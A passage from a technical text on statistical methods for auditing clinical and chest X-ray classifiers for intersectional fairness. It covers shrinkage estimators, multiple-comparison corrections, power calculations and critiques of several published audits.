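Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) warn in *SureMap* that shrinkage biases an audit towards finding less disparity and can lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. They advise looking at confidence intervals as well as the estimates. Printing the raw count, here two out of five, beside the shrunken estimate also helps.

### Structured regression

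Pulling every cell's estimate towards the overall mean doesn't use information about the cell's race, insurance and income. If sensitivity is low for Black patients and also low for Medicaid patients, the best guess for Black patients on Medicaid is below the overall mean. Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression uses this information by fitting one linear model to the error rates of all the cells.

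The auditor first calculates the raw sensitivity of each cell, then describes the cell with yes-or-no indicators. There is one indicator for each attribute value, such as Black or Medicaid, and one for the cell itself. The model is:

sensitivity of a cell = baseline + the coefficients of its indicators

All cells of Black patients share the "Black" coefficient, so each of them helps to estimate it. Each cell also has its own coefficient, which lets its sensitivity differ from the sum of the attribute effects. With these cell coefficients, the model could reproduce the raw sensitivities exactly, including their noise.

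A penalty on large coefficients, the lasso, prevents this. The auditor chooses the coefficients that minimise:

sum over cells of (predicted − raw sensitivity)² / variance of the raw sensitivity + λ × sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes

Dividing by the variance gives more influence to cells with more precise estimates. The model returns the raw sensitivities if λ is zero and the same weighted average for every cell if λ is very large. At intermediate values, the lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

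In the earlier example, the attribute effects predict a sensitivity of 0.75 for Black patients on Medicaid, but the measured value is 0.60, a departure of 0.15. If λ is 20, the variance is 0.16 divided by the group's number of positives, and the other coefficients are fixed, the penalty shrinks this departure by 1.6 divided by the number of positives, stopping at zero. With five positives, the reduction would be 0.32, which is more than the whole departure, so the estimate is 0.75. With 20 positives, the reduction is 0.08 and the estimate is 0.68. With 200, the reduction is 0.008 and the estimate is 0.61.

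A small cell has too little data to give a reliable estimate of its own variance. Herlihy and colleagues bootstrap each cell, convert the result to a variance per patient, average these across cells with more weight on large ones, and divide the average by each cell's size. For sensitivity, it makes sense to use the number of positive cases as the size.

The team chooses λ by ten-fold cross-validation. They split the test data into ten parts with the same mix of cells, fit the model on nine parts, check its predictions on the tenth, and repeat this for each part and each candidate λ. A cell with five positives has none in at least five of the ten parts, so larger cells largely determine how strongly the method shrinks the estimates for small ones.

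Ordinary confidence intervals would be too narrow because they ignore the bias that the lasso introduces. The team therefore adds a second regression that penalises only the features the lasso dropped. It then repeats the whole procedure on artificial data made by reshuffling the differences between predicted and measured values. The spread of the results gives the interval.

### The test on diabetes patients

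Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on hospital records. They trained a model to predict whether diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and treated its error rates on 73,988 other admissions as the true rates against which to check the method's estimates. They then drew 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions each from those 73,988. Combining four racial groups, four age groups and two genders gave 32 subgroups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients and a quarter fewer than 10.

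The team compared five methods on six measures, including the false negative rate and AUC. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and the James–Stein estimator all came much closer to the true values than raw estimates did. The James–Stein estimator is an older method that shrinks every group's estimate by the same proportion. The improvement was largest in cells of 25 patients or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. Empirical Bayes was slightly better in larger cells. The three performed similarly enough that the team recommends choosing by convenience, and structured regression has an established way to calculate intervals.

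Those intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and were up to 20 percent narrower than the standard ones. Since width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a 20 percent reduction is equivalent to having about 56 percent more patients. A cell with 19 positives would effectively have 30, still only about half of the 61 needed for a margin of 10 percentage points. The point estimates therefore improve much more than the auditor's certainty about them. Coverage is also averaged over all 32 cells, so it could look good even if the intervals regularly missed the true value in one unusual cell.

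SureMap, which shares two authors with structured regression, replaces the lasso with normal distributions for the overall level, each attribute's effects and each cell's departure from them. It chooses the amount of shrinkage using a formula that estimates the error from the same data, so it doesn't need cross-validation. On the diabetes data, Khodak and colleagues found it significantly more accurate than structured regression, especially in small groups. However, they left out groups with fewer than 40 patients in the full dataset because those groups' true rates were unknown.

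Most of SureMap's advantage came from modeling the overall level and the effects of single attributes. In a test with census data split by race, sex and age, adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse. The method is accurate mainly because it assumes that each intersectional group resembles the larger single-attribute groups it belongs to, which is an assumption an intersectional audit is supposed to check.

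Khodak and colleagues also tried combining results from several users of the same model. In census data from 50 US states and territories, this typically halved the error of the raw estimates and helped in all but two. Hospitals that use the same X-ray classifier could similarly exchange counts and error rates for each cell, without sharing images.

### Testing for harm specific to a combination

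An auditor can also use structured regression to test whether a cell's poor result is more than the sum of its attributes' effects. The auditor fits one model with only the attribute indicators and another that adds interaction terms, such as Black × Medicaid. An F-test then checks whether the extra terms improve the fit more than expected by chance. Both models leave out the lasso and the indicators for individual cells, because those indicators would make the fit perfect.

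Herlihy and colleagues checked the test by adding artificial error rates to the diabetes data. The test detected an interaction between age and race when they built one in (*p* = 0.002) and found none when the two effects only added up (*p* = 0.089). However, it also found a strong interaction when the error rate depended only on how many diagnoses patients had. A significant interaction can therefore reflect a clinical difference that the model describes poorly.

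The team found no significant variation between groups in the real model's false negative rate. Adding race, age and gender to a model with a single common rate gave a *p*-value of 0.47. But the confidence intervals were so wide that the test could have missed large differences, and the team concluded that the sample was too small to settle the question. It did find differences in the false positive rate, which it could estimate from far more patients.

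To test for interactions between attributes on real data, the team analysed errors by five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings of 105 Black and White speakers. When the team treated every recording as independent, it found evidence of an interaction between race and gender (*p* < 0.001). When it averaged each speaker's recordings first, it found evidence of separate effects of race and gender but not of an interaction. The team accepted the second analysis and noted that an interaction could still exist. An X-ray auditor who counts repeat images of one patient as separate patients could make the same mistake.

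The test has very little power in an audit of eight cells if the eight sensitivities are its only data points. The additive model uses four coefficients and the three pairwise interactions use three more, leaving one degree of freedom to estimate the noise, so the F statistic would have to exceed about 216 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

### Modelling the classifier's scores

Counting only hits and misses discards information, because a patient with the disease who scores just below the threshold counts the same as one who scores near zero. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) instead fit a distribution to the scores, with a centre that depends on the patient's group, disease status and other characteristics. They then simulate scores from it and calculate the error rates. If the patients with the disease in a cell had normally distributed scores with a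 mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15, about 84 percent would score above a threshold of 0.45, so the estimated sensitivity would be 0.84. The fitted distributions also give the false positive rate and AUC.

Miller and colleagues tested this on simulated heart-risk scores and on the same diabetes records that Herlihy and colleagues later used. The gains were largest in small groups, but they depended on choosing a suitable model. When the simulated scores included interactions between attributes that the fitted model omitted, the model's AUC estimates were much worse than the raw ones. Miller and colleagues suggest checking how well the model predicts held-out scores, and returning to raw estimates if a simple smoothed histogram of the group's scores predicts them better. That check is weakest in groups with few positive cases, where a wrong model is also most dangerous.

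The intervals were slightly too narrow in the team's own tests. In the comparison by Herlihy and colleagues, they were the narrowest and contained the true value far less often than they should have. Miller and colleagues add that sharing data makes the groups' estimates depend on one another, which complicates measuring the gap between them. An auditor can't combine two groups' standard errors as if the estimates were independent.

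### Bayesian multilevel models

A multilevel model describes patients and groups together. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, use one in which each cell's rate varies around the prediction of an additive model:

log-odds of the cell's rate = additive prediction + the cell's own deviation

The log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), a scale that keeps every estimate of *p* between 0 and 1. The deviations follow a normal distribution whose spread is estimated from the data. The fewer patients a cell has, the more its estimate is pulled toward the additive prediction. To audit sensitivity, the auditor would fit the model only to patients who have the condition, with the outcome being whether the classifier flagged each one.

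Adding the effects on the log-odds scale gives a slightly different prediction. In the earlier example, the predicted sensitivity for Black patients on Medicaid falls from 0.75 to 0.72.

Foulds and colleagues tested how well several models could recover the ratio between the best- and worst-treated groups from 1 percent of a dataset. They had no independent measure of the true ratio, so they compared each result with the median of all the models' estimates from the full data. With US census data, the raw estimate was typically off by a factor of about eight and the multilevel estimate by a factor of about 1.4. With data on the COMPAS reoffending score, the factors were about 1.7 and 1.5, and a Bayesian model without separate cell deviations was off by only about 1.2. The results show that the multilevel model needs less data to produce a stable estimate, but they are weaker evidence that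 the estimate is correct.

A multilevel model produces a range of plausible values for each cell, but that range depends on the assumed distribution, as in empirical Bayes. If the classifier performs similarly on seven cells and poorly on the eighth, the seven similar cells lower the model's estimate of how much cells vary. The model then moves its estimate for the eighth cell towards the others, unless that cell has enough positive cases to prevent this.

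### Bounds from marginal groups

Another approach is to calculate how large the disparity between cells could be from the marginal groups, without estimating each cell. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) prove that this calculation is exact under two conditions. For sensitivity, the attributes must be independent among all positives, and also independent both among the positives that the classifier flags and among those it misses. The ratios for the separate attributes then multiply. If the highest sensitivity is 1.1 times the lowest for race, 1.2 times for insurance and 1.1 times for income, the best-served cell has about 1.45 times the sensitivity of the worst-served cell (1.1 × 1.2 × 1.1).

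The second condition excludes many of the disparities the auditor is looking for. In the earlier table, sensitivity was 0.7 in two cells and 0.9 in the other two. Each cell had 100 positives, so race and insurance were unrelated among the positives. But the classifier flagged 70 Black patients on Medicaid and 90 with private insurance, compared with 90 White patients on Medicaid and 70 with private insurance, so race and insurance were related among the flagged patients. The marginal ratios were all 1, which would suggest no disparity, although the true ratio was 0.9/0.7 = 1.29.

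When the conditions fail, Molina and Loiseau add a margin that grows as the attributes become more strongly related. The resulting bound covers most randomly chosen pairs of patients, and in their experiments they allowed 10 percent of pairs to exceed it. If Black patients on Medicaid make up 1.7 percent of the data, only about 3.4 percent of pairs include one of them, so all of those pairs could exceed the bound without breaking the 10 percent limit.

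Molina and Loiseau call their bounds "not very effective" because they were far above the true disparities in census data. Their approximation, which leaves out the margin, came closer, particularly when they combined closely related attributes into one. It is most useful when there are many attributes (eight in that test) and most cells are empty, so an auditor with three attributes gains little from it.

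### Using unlabelled images

All of these methods reuse labelled data. Hospitals also have large numbers of images that no expert has labelled, and an auditor can run the classifier on them at little cost. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* combines the two. For each group, the auditor uses the labelled images to learn how the probability of disease depends on the classifier's score and on other known facts, such as age. The auditor then assigns a probability to every unlabelled image and calculates:

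sensitivity = sum of the probabilities of flagged images / sum of the probabilities of all images

If four unlabelled images have disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 and the classifier flags the first two, it catches an expected 1.5 of 2.0 diseased cases, so the estimated sensitivity is 0.75. The probability model must include both the classifier's score and its yes-or-no flag. If it does, and there is enough labelled data, errors in the model's shape don't bias the result, although a poor model saves less labelling.

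The CheXpert audit compared the detection of enlarged hearts in men and women, using 500 images labelled by radiologists and 64,740 unlabelled ones. Adding the unlabelled images cut the variance of the estimated sensitivity gap by 60.9 percent, as much as increasing the number of labelled images from 500 to about 1,280 would. This made the confidence interval about 37 percent narrower, and the interval suggested a possible difference between the sexes. A second audit tested a model that detects depression from hospital notes at the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. There, the method cut the variance of the estimated gaps between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5 percent, and the audit found no significant difference.

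Neither audit tested intersectional groups, and the CheXpert data available to the team lacked race and economic information. The method also requires enough labelled images in every group to estimate how scores relate to disease. If 1.7 percent of 500 randomly chosen images came from Black patients on Medicaid, there would be eight or nine such images, and at 3 percent prevalence probably none would show the finding. Tens of thousands of unlabelled images can't replace those missing positives. The auditor would have to label more images chosen at random from this group, or assume that a given score indicates the same probability of disease for these patients as for others.

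A rival method assumes a fixed mathematical relationship between score and disease. In simulations where this assumption was wrong, its 95 percent intervals contained the true sensitivity gap only about 70 percent of the time with 400 labelled cases. With 1,000 labelled cases, the share fell below 40 percent because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

The labelled images must also be a random sample from the same patient population as the unlabelled ones. If radiologists label mainly the scans that doctors found difficult, a score of 0.6 may mean something different in the labelled set than in the unlabelled set. Using unlabelled images from another hospital can cause the same problem. An auditor of MIMIC-CXR could meet this condition by having radiologists label a random sample of patients and using the software's labels as one more predictor for the remaining images.

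## Testing whether a gap is real and how much data that takes

The intensive care model of Al Noman and colleagues predicted 17 of 18 deaths among Black women on Medicare but only 2 of 5 among Black women with other insurance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the model is equally likely to miss a death in either group. The model missed four of the 23 deaths. There are 8,855 ways to choose four patients from 23, and 185 of them include three or four of the five women with other insurance. The p-value is therefore 185/8,855, or about 0.02, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

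That threshold makes sense only if the auditor planned to compare just these two cells. The study had 30 cells, which make 435 pairs, and anyone reading the results table will notice the most extreme pair. If an auditor tests all 435 pairs at 0.05, even a perfectly fair model can produce about 22 false alarms on average, or somewhat fewer with exact tests on tiny cells.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent. With 435 comparisons, the threshold is 0.05/435, or about 0.0001, and the observed p-value of 0.02 is far above it. If the model had missed all five deaths in the second cell, the p-value would have been 0.00018, still above the threshold. Counting only the 17 cells with at least five deaths leaves 136 pairs and raises the threshold to about 0.0004, but the observed p-value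 is still too high.

Smaller audits have the same problem. Eight cells make 28 pairs. If the classifier serves all eight equally well and each has plenty of positives, an auditor who tests every pair at 0.05 will find at least one "significant" difference in about half of audits.

### Planned comparisons and false discoveries

The easiest remedy is to make fewer comparisons. An auditor who compares each of eight cells with all other patients runs eight tests instead of 28, and the Bonferroni threshold rises to 0.006. An auditor who cares mainly about one cell can test a single comparison and keep the full 0.05, but only if they write down that comparison before seeing any error rates. Any other striking result is a hypothesis to test on new patients.

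Bonferroni is also strict about what counts as a failure, since a single false alarm among hundreds of comparisons is enough. For an audit that produces a list of cells to investigate, a few false entries may be tolerable. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged cells that don't belong on the list. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which:

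*k*-th smallest p-value ≤ (*k*/*m*) × allowed rate

The auditor then flags the cells with the *k* smallest p-values. Suppose eight tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.021 and four above 0.2. At an allowed rate of 5 percent, the first four limits are 0.006, 0.013, 0.019 and 0.025, so the procedure flags four cells. Bonferroni would flag only the first.

### Permutation tests

Another approach is to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the largest one observed. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to fairness measures. For sensitivity, the auditor takes all the positive cases, shuffles their group labels at random and recalculates the gap between the best and worst cells. After a few thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the observed one.

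Suppose eight cells have 20 positives each, and the largest gap between any two is 0.30. Chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.25, and about a third of shuffles would reach 0.30, so chance could easily explain the result. The auditor doesn't need to correct for comparing 28 pairs, because the test also takes the largest gap among all 28 in every shuffle. A small p-value is evidence only that the cells aren't all alike. Finding out which cell is responsible takes further tests.

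The auditor should shuffle group labels separately among patients with and without the disease, as Roy and colleagues do. Otherwise, a difference in how common the disease is could look like a difference in error rates. If patients have several X-rays, the auditor should move all of a patient's images together, just as the bootstrap should resample whole patients rather than single images.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

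A court or hospital may want to know how large the gap could be in each group, as well as whether one exists. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds that are all correct at the same time with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. Applied to missed disease, the method works like this:

1. For each cell, subtract the overall miss rate from the cell's miss rate to get its excess.
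2. Resample the test set with replacement, recalculate every excess, and record how far each one moved relative to what is normal for a cell of its size.
3. Keep only the largest of these movements.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and find the value that 95 percent of the largest movements stay below.
5. Widen every cell's estimate by that amount, scaled to its size.

Because step 3 uses the largest movement in any cell, the auditor can look at all the results, pick the worst cell and still trust its bound. Using the largest movement also widens the bounds for every cell, especially very small ones. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, halving a cell's size widens its margin by about 41 percent as long as the cell makes up more than 1 percent of the data. Below 1 percent, each halving makes the margin four times as wide.

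The guarantee also holds only in large samples. Cherian and Candès tested 90 percent bounds on simulated data with 55 overlapping groups. With 100 to 400 cases, all the bounds were correct in only 81 to 85 percent of trials, rising to about 88 percent with 800 or 1,600 cases. Of the groups that truly met the chosen error limit, the method certified 15 percent with 100 cases and 74 percent with 1,600.

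To find badly served groups, Cherian and Candès use the less strict false discovery rate. They examined the COMPAS reoffending scores of 6,781 defendants across about 50 overlapping groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and allowed 10 percent of flags to be false. Earlier work had found high false positive rates among Black defendants. Their audit traced these mainly to younger Black defendants and also flagged nearly every other group under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

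The method estimates each cell's uncertainty with the bootstrap, which needs care when cells are tiny. If the classifier misses every positive in a cell, the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty is close to zero, and the auditor could flag the cell based on just two patients.

### Changing the test with the size of the group

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use one test for large groups and another for small ones. They mostly study whether a group receives favourable decisions at a different rate from everyone else. To choose the test, they count the people with and without a favourable decision, both inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the normal approximation. If any is smaller, they use a Bayesian method that starts by treating all values of the underlying probabilities as equally likely, updates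 them with the data, and simulates a 95 percent range for the gap. The group fails the test if the range excludes zero.

The team trained models on US census data and on COMPAS data, splitting each dataset at random into training and test sets 20 times. It compared its test with the common rule that any gap above 0.1 is unfair. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed rule found a violation in about half of the splits, while the new test gave the same answer every time. In large groups, the new test also found reliable gaps below the 0.1 cutoff.

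One census group, girls under 18 of "other" race, had two people in the test data. The normal approximation gave a range of −0.204 to −0.192 for their gap, which is far too precise for two people and would count as significant. The Bayesian range was −0.19 to 0.49. Across all census groups and splits, lowering the minimum count from 30 to one raised the number of violations from 1,097 to 1,159, and most of the extra ones are probably false alarms.

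For sensitivity, the four counts are detected and missed positives inside and outside the cell. At a sensitivity of 0.80, a cell needs about 150 positives before it has 30 misses, so nearly every intersectional cell in an X-ray audit would get the Bayesian test. That test can find a gap on weak evidence. Suppose the classifier detects 80 percent of positives elsewhere and 2 of 5 in one cell. The Bayesian range for the cell's sensitivity is 0.12 to 0.78, so the test finds a gap. But a classifier that was equally sensitive in the cell would still detect two or fewer of five about 6 percent of the time.

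Ferrara and colleagues don't correct for testing many groups. A false alarm rate of 6 percent is acceptable for one group, but with eight groups the chance of at least one false alarm is about 38 percent. Adapting the test to the size of each group doesn't remove the need for a correction.

### The Fairlogue study

Souligne and Subbian released software for intersectional audits of clinical models in *FairLogue* (2026). Their follow-up paper, *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026), applies it to two published prediction models that use health records from All of Us, a large US research programme. The audit covers race and gender, but not insurance or medical images. It is one of the few clinical audits to compare intersectional gaps with what chance would produce.

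One model predicts strokes within two years in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Its test set had 2,383 patients, 353 of whom had a stroke.

| Groups compared | Sensitivity gap | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 0.018 | 0.101 |
| Men and women | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| All four combinations | 0.094 | 0.103 |

For any model, the combined gap is at least as large as either single-attribute gap, because each single-attribute group's sensitivity is an average of the sensitivities of the combined groups within it. Souligne and Subbian take the larger combined gaps as evidence that single-attribute audits underestimate disparities, but a model that made its errors at random could produce them too.

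Chance can also explain the size of the gaps. Suppose strokes are spread across the cells in proportion to their number of patients, and the true sensitivity is 0.80 in every cell. The measured gap would average about 0.04 by race, 0.03 by gender and 0.10 across the four cells. The study's sensitivity gaps are no larger than these averages.

Souligne and Subbian reached a similar result by assigning patients to groups at random and calculating a "u-value", which measures how extreme the real gap is compared with the random ones. For the stroke model, the u-values were close to zero. For the model that predicts bleeding in people who take certain antidepressants, the average u-values for missed bleeds ranged from 0.14 to 0.315, above the study's limit of 0.10, but the confidence intervals for the cells overlapped heavily. They conclude that most gaps were comparable to those between random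 groups.

Overlapping intervals only weakly support that conclusion, because two estimates can differ significantly while their 95 percent intervals overlap. If the estimates are equally precise, a difference is significant at 2.8 times the standard error of either one, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.9 times. The stroke result was also nearly certain in advance, because the study's criterion allowed real gaps to exceed the random ones by up to 0.10, and the real sensitivity gap was only 0.094.

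The study calls the random assignment a counterfactual analysis and suggests that the gaps probably come from other differences between the groups, such as their other illnesses, rather than from discrimination by the model. Random assignment can't show this. If Black women had more of some illness that makes strokes harder to predict, the model would have lower sensitivity for them, and that gap would disappear when the group labels were shuffled, so the real gap would stand out from the random ones. A gap that doesn't stand out may be due to chance, or may be real but too small to detect with so few strokes, and in either case the analysis doesn't identify a cause.

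The u-value comes from *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2022). If doctors treat the patients whom a model rates as high-risk, and the treatment works, correct warnings look like false alarms. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore estimate the error rates the model would have had if nobody had been treated. They avoid asking what would happen if a patient had a different race or gender, because the causal assumptions behind that question are hard to establish. An X-ray auditor rarely needs the correction for treatment, since treatment after the X-ray can't change whether there was fluid around the lungs when it was taken.

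In their first study, Souligne and Subbian audited a model that predicts glaucoma surgery. The model had a sensitivity gap of 0.33 across combinations of race and gender, and its u-values again approached zero. They advise caution because race and gender were only weakly related to the outcome. A gap of 33 percentage points would be alarming if real, so an auditor should check how likely the test was to detect a gap that large.

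### How many positives a test needs

That likelihood is called power. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, which means that if a gap of the stated size exists, four out of five audits will find it. For two cells with true sensitivities *s*₁ and *s*₂, tested at the 0.05 threshold, the approximate requirement is:

positives per cell = 7.84 × [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)] / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²

To tell a sensitivity of 0.70 from one of 0.80, an auditor needs 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16)/0.01, or about 290 positives in each cell. At 3 percent prevalence, a cell needs about 9,700 images to include that many positives. If the cell holds 1.7 percent of the data, as estimated earlier for Black patients on Medicaid, the test set needs about 570,000 images. MIMIC-CXR has about 377,000 images in total, and most are usually set aside for training.

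The table repeats the calculation for other gaps, always compared with a sensitivity of 0.80.

| Sensitivity in the worse cell | Positives per cell | Images from the cell | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1,090 | 36,000 | 2.1 million |
| 0.70 | 290 | 9,700 | 570,000 |
| 0.60 | 78 | 2,600 | 150,000 |
| 0.50 | 36 | 1,200 | 70,000 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 650 | 38,000 |

With a test set of about 37,000 images, a tenth of MIMIC-CXR, the auditor can expect to notice a problem with one finding in a cell only if the classifier detects about half as many of the cell's patients with that finding as it should. This assumes one image per patient and a single planned comparison. A design effect of 2 doubles the required sample size, and so does a Bonferroni correction for the 28 pairwise comparisons among eight cells.

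An auditor can reduce the data needed by comparing the cell with all other patients instead of with another small cell. The larger group adds almost no uncertainty, so about 165 positives are enough to detect a difference between 0.70 and 0.80. Measuring the underdiagnosis rate reduces the data needed far more, because every ill patient counts. About two thirds of MIMIC-CXR images have some finding, so finding 290 ill patients requires about 430 images from the cell and a test set of about 26,000.

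Choosing which images to label reduces the data needed more than choosing a better test does. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the data requirement grows with the number of groups for any test of the largest gap, but their proof assumes that groups are equally common and that patients are drawn at random from the whole population. A hospital can instead search its archive for patients in one cell and label only their images. In the earlier example, that means labelling 9,700 images for that cell instead of 570,000 overall.

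### What significance tracks

Roy and colleagues examined how statistical power affects which disparities an audit reports. They tested 15 single attributes in artificial records for 16 diseases. The gap by race averaged 0.274 and was significant for 11 diseases. The gap by food security (whether people can reliably get enough to eat) averaged only 0.185 but was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine positive cases, compared with 123 in the smaller food security group.

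For each attribute, the team calculated a minimum detectable gap from the number of positives in its smallest group:

minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / positives)

It then divided each measured gap by this minimum. Across the 15 attributes, the number of diseases with a significant result had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the raw gap and 0.78 with the divided gap. Which disparities are significant therefore depends partly on which attributes have enough data. For the combination of race and insurance, the minimum was 1.02. No gap can exceed 1, so by this measure the test data were insufficient to detect any disparity between those cells.

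The minimum is only a rough guide. Twelve attributes had gaps below their own minimum, yet ten of those were significant in at least 11 diseases. The formula uses only the positives in the smallest group, but the largest gap may be between bigger groups or in the false positive rate, which the auditor can estimate from many more patients. The study's separate power table is also inconsistent, because it lists a minimum detectable gap of 0.016 for groups of 8,000 patients but only 73 percent power to detect a gap of 0.05, which is three times as large.

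### Showing that groups are served equally

The age gap in the same study averaged 0.113 and wasn't significant for any disease. But the minimum detectable gap for age was 0.33, so some audits could have missed a gap nearly three times the measured one. A finding of "no significant difference by age" is therefore weak evidence that the model treats age groups alike.

The problem with an ordinary test is that it treats a model as fair until the data show otherwise. Himmelreich and colleagues call this the optimist's approach and contrast it with a pessimist's, which treats the model as unfair until the data show otherwise. Suppose the required sensitivity is 0.70 and the classifier detects 16 of the 20 positive cases in a subgroup, a sensitivity of 0.80. The one-sided confidence limits are 0.65 (lower) and 0.95 (upper). The optimist passes the classifier because the upper limit is above 0.70,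 and the pessimist fails it because the lower limit is below 0.70. At the same measured sensitivity, the pessimist would need about 44 positive cases to pass it.

The optimist's rule also rewards developers for testing few patients from badly served groups, while the pessimist's gives them a reason to test more.

An equivalence test checks whether the gap between two cells is acceptably small. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and then calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between the cells. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the auditor can conclude that the cells are equivalent to within that margin. When the true gap is at least as large as the margin, the test has at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding equivalence.

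If two cells each have a measured sensitivity of 0.80, the interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 0.17 with 30 positives per cell, and from −0.05 to 0.05 with 300. An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either case, but only the larger audit shows equivalence within a margin of 10 percentage points. If the true sensitivities are both 0.80, an auditor needs about 275 positives per cell for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within 10 points, and about 1,100 for the same chance within 5 points.

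Clinicians and patients are better placed than the auditor to choose the margin, which statistics can't determine. A margin of 5 points means accepting that the classifier may miss five more of every 100 ill patients in one group than in another. Clinicians and patients have to set the margin before seeing the results, so that the auditor can't pick one just wide enough for the classifier to pass.

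The auditor can claim that all eight cells meet the standard only if every cell passes its own test. This needs no Bonferroni correction, because a badly served cell has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. But if each test has 80 percent power and the results are independent, a classifier that serves everyone equally will pass all eight tests only about 17 percent of the time.

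## An audit of eight race, insurance and income groups in MIMIC-CXR

In *Looking Beyond What You See*, Moukheiber, Mahindre and colleagues (2023) divided MIMIC-CXR into eight groups by race, insurance and income, and tested whether retraining part of a classifier would make its error rates more equal across the groups. This early study is a short workshop paper that the team posted online in 2024, and no later X-ray audit seems to have combined the same three attributes. It reports only a few averages, so the value of its results depends heavily on how the team formed the groups and how many images it tested.

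### What the groups stand for

The team took race from the hospital's records and sorted patients into White and non-White. It based income and insurance on where patients lived, using the median household income of the patient's census tract and the share of people under 65 in the patient's county who had no insurance. It split each of these two measures into a high and a low group but didn't publish the cut-offs. Because the insurance measure is county-wide, a patient on Medicaid and a privately insured patient in the same county fall into the same insurance group.

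| Race | Area income | "Insurance" | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | High | Low | 50,499 |
| Non-White | Low | High | 26,261 |
| White | Low | Low | 20,638 |
| White | Low | High | 20,308 |
| White | High | High | 13,214 |
| Non-White | Low | Low | 10,650 |
| Non-White | High | Low | 9,666 |
| Non-White | High | High | 5,261 |

The eight counts add up to 156,497, but the study's stated total is 193,730. The other 37,233 images may come from patients with no recorded race or area, or one of the numbers may be a misprint.

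Uninsured rates vary little between Massachusetts counties. WBUR's *Find The Uninsured Rate In Your Mass. Town* (2015) gives 5.7 percent for Suffolk County, which contains Boston, and 2.5 percent for neighbouring Norfolk County in 2009–2013. Worcester Business Journal's *Pulse check* lists the highest rates for the same years as 7.6 percent in Dukes County and 7.3 percent in Nantucket, both island counties that probably send few patients to a Boston hospital. Rates for people under 65 are a little higher because nearly everyone older has Medicare. Across the US in 2011, they ranged from 3.1 percent in Norfolk County to 46.0 percent in part of Alaska, according to SHADAC's *Census Bureau Releases 2011 Health Insurance Estimates for All U.S. Counties* (2013).

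About 94 percent of people in Suffolk, the "badly insured" county, have insurance, compared with about 97 percent in Norfolk, the "well insured" one. If a classifier's sensitivity were 20 percentage points lower for uninsured patients, comparing the two counties would show a gap of only about 0.6 points, far too small for any audit to detect.

Uninsured rates differ much more between smaller areas than between counties. Within Suffolk County, the rate was 5.3 percent in Boston and 10.8 percent in Chelsea. WBUR (2019) later reported rates from zero to 25.8 percent across Massachusetts communities, with a state average of 2.8 percent. A county figure averages out most of this variation, so it mainly reflects which county the patient lives in, along with everything else that differs between Boston and its suburbs.

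The labels "high" and "low" are also ambiguous. The team describes them as high and low insurance coverage, but the underlying variable is the percentage of people without insurance, so "high" could instead mean many uninsured people. The counts fit this second reading better. In the table, 77 percent of images from high-income areas have "low" insurance, compared with 40 percent of images from low-income areas. It would be odd if richer areas were mostly in the counties with worse coverage. Similarly, 61 percent of non-White patients' images have "high" insurance, compared with 32 percent for White patients, and Suffolk County has both a high uninsured rate and the state's largest share of non-White residents. Depending on the reading, the group with all three disadvantages has either 10,650 images or 26,261.

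The study took its income data from the database that Yang and colleagues built and, like their own audit, seems to have used finer figures than the released county ones. Its two income groups are almost equal, with 77,857 and 78,640 images. Such an even split is much easier to get with hundreds of tracts than with 14 counties, because assigning a whole county to one group moves many patients at once. The insurance groups, which do use counties, are less even, with 91,453 and 65,044 images.

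### Retraining the last layer

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to produce the scores. Last-layer retraining keeps the features and learns new weights. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tests this method on photographs of water birds and land birds, among other data. Most water birds in the training photos are on water, so a network can do well by relying on the background, though it usually also learns what the birds look like. Retraining the last layer on photos in which every combination of bird and background is equally common can shift the decision from the background to the bird.

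That version of the method is called Deep Feature Reweighting. Hill and colleagues found that it works mainly because the data is balanced. When they retrained the last layer on new images with the same imbalance as the original training set, accuracy in the worst group was no better than with ordinary training.

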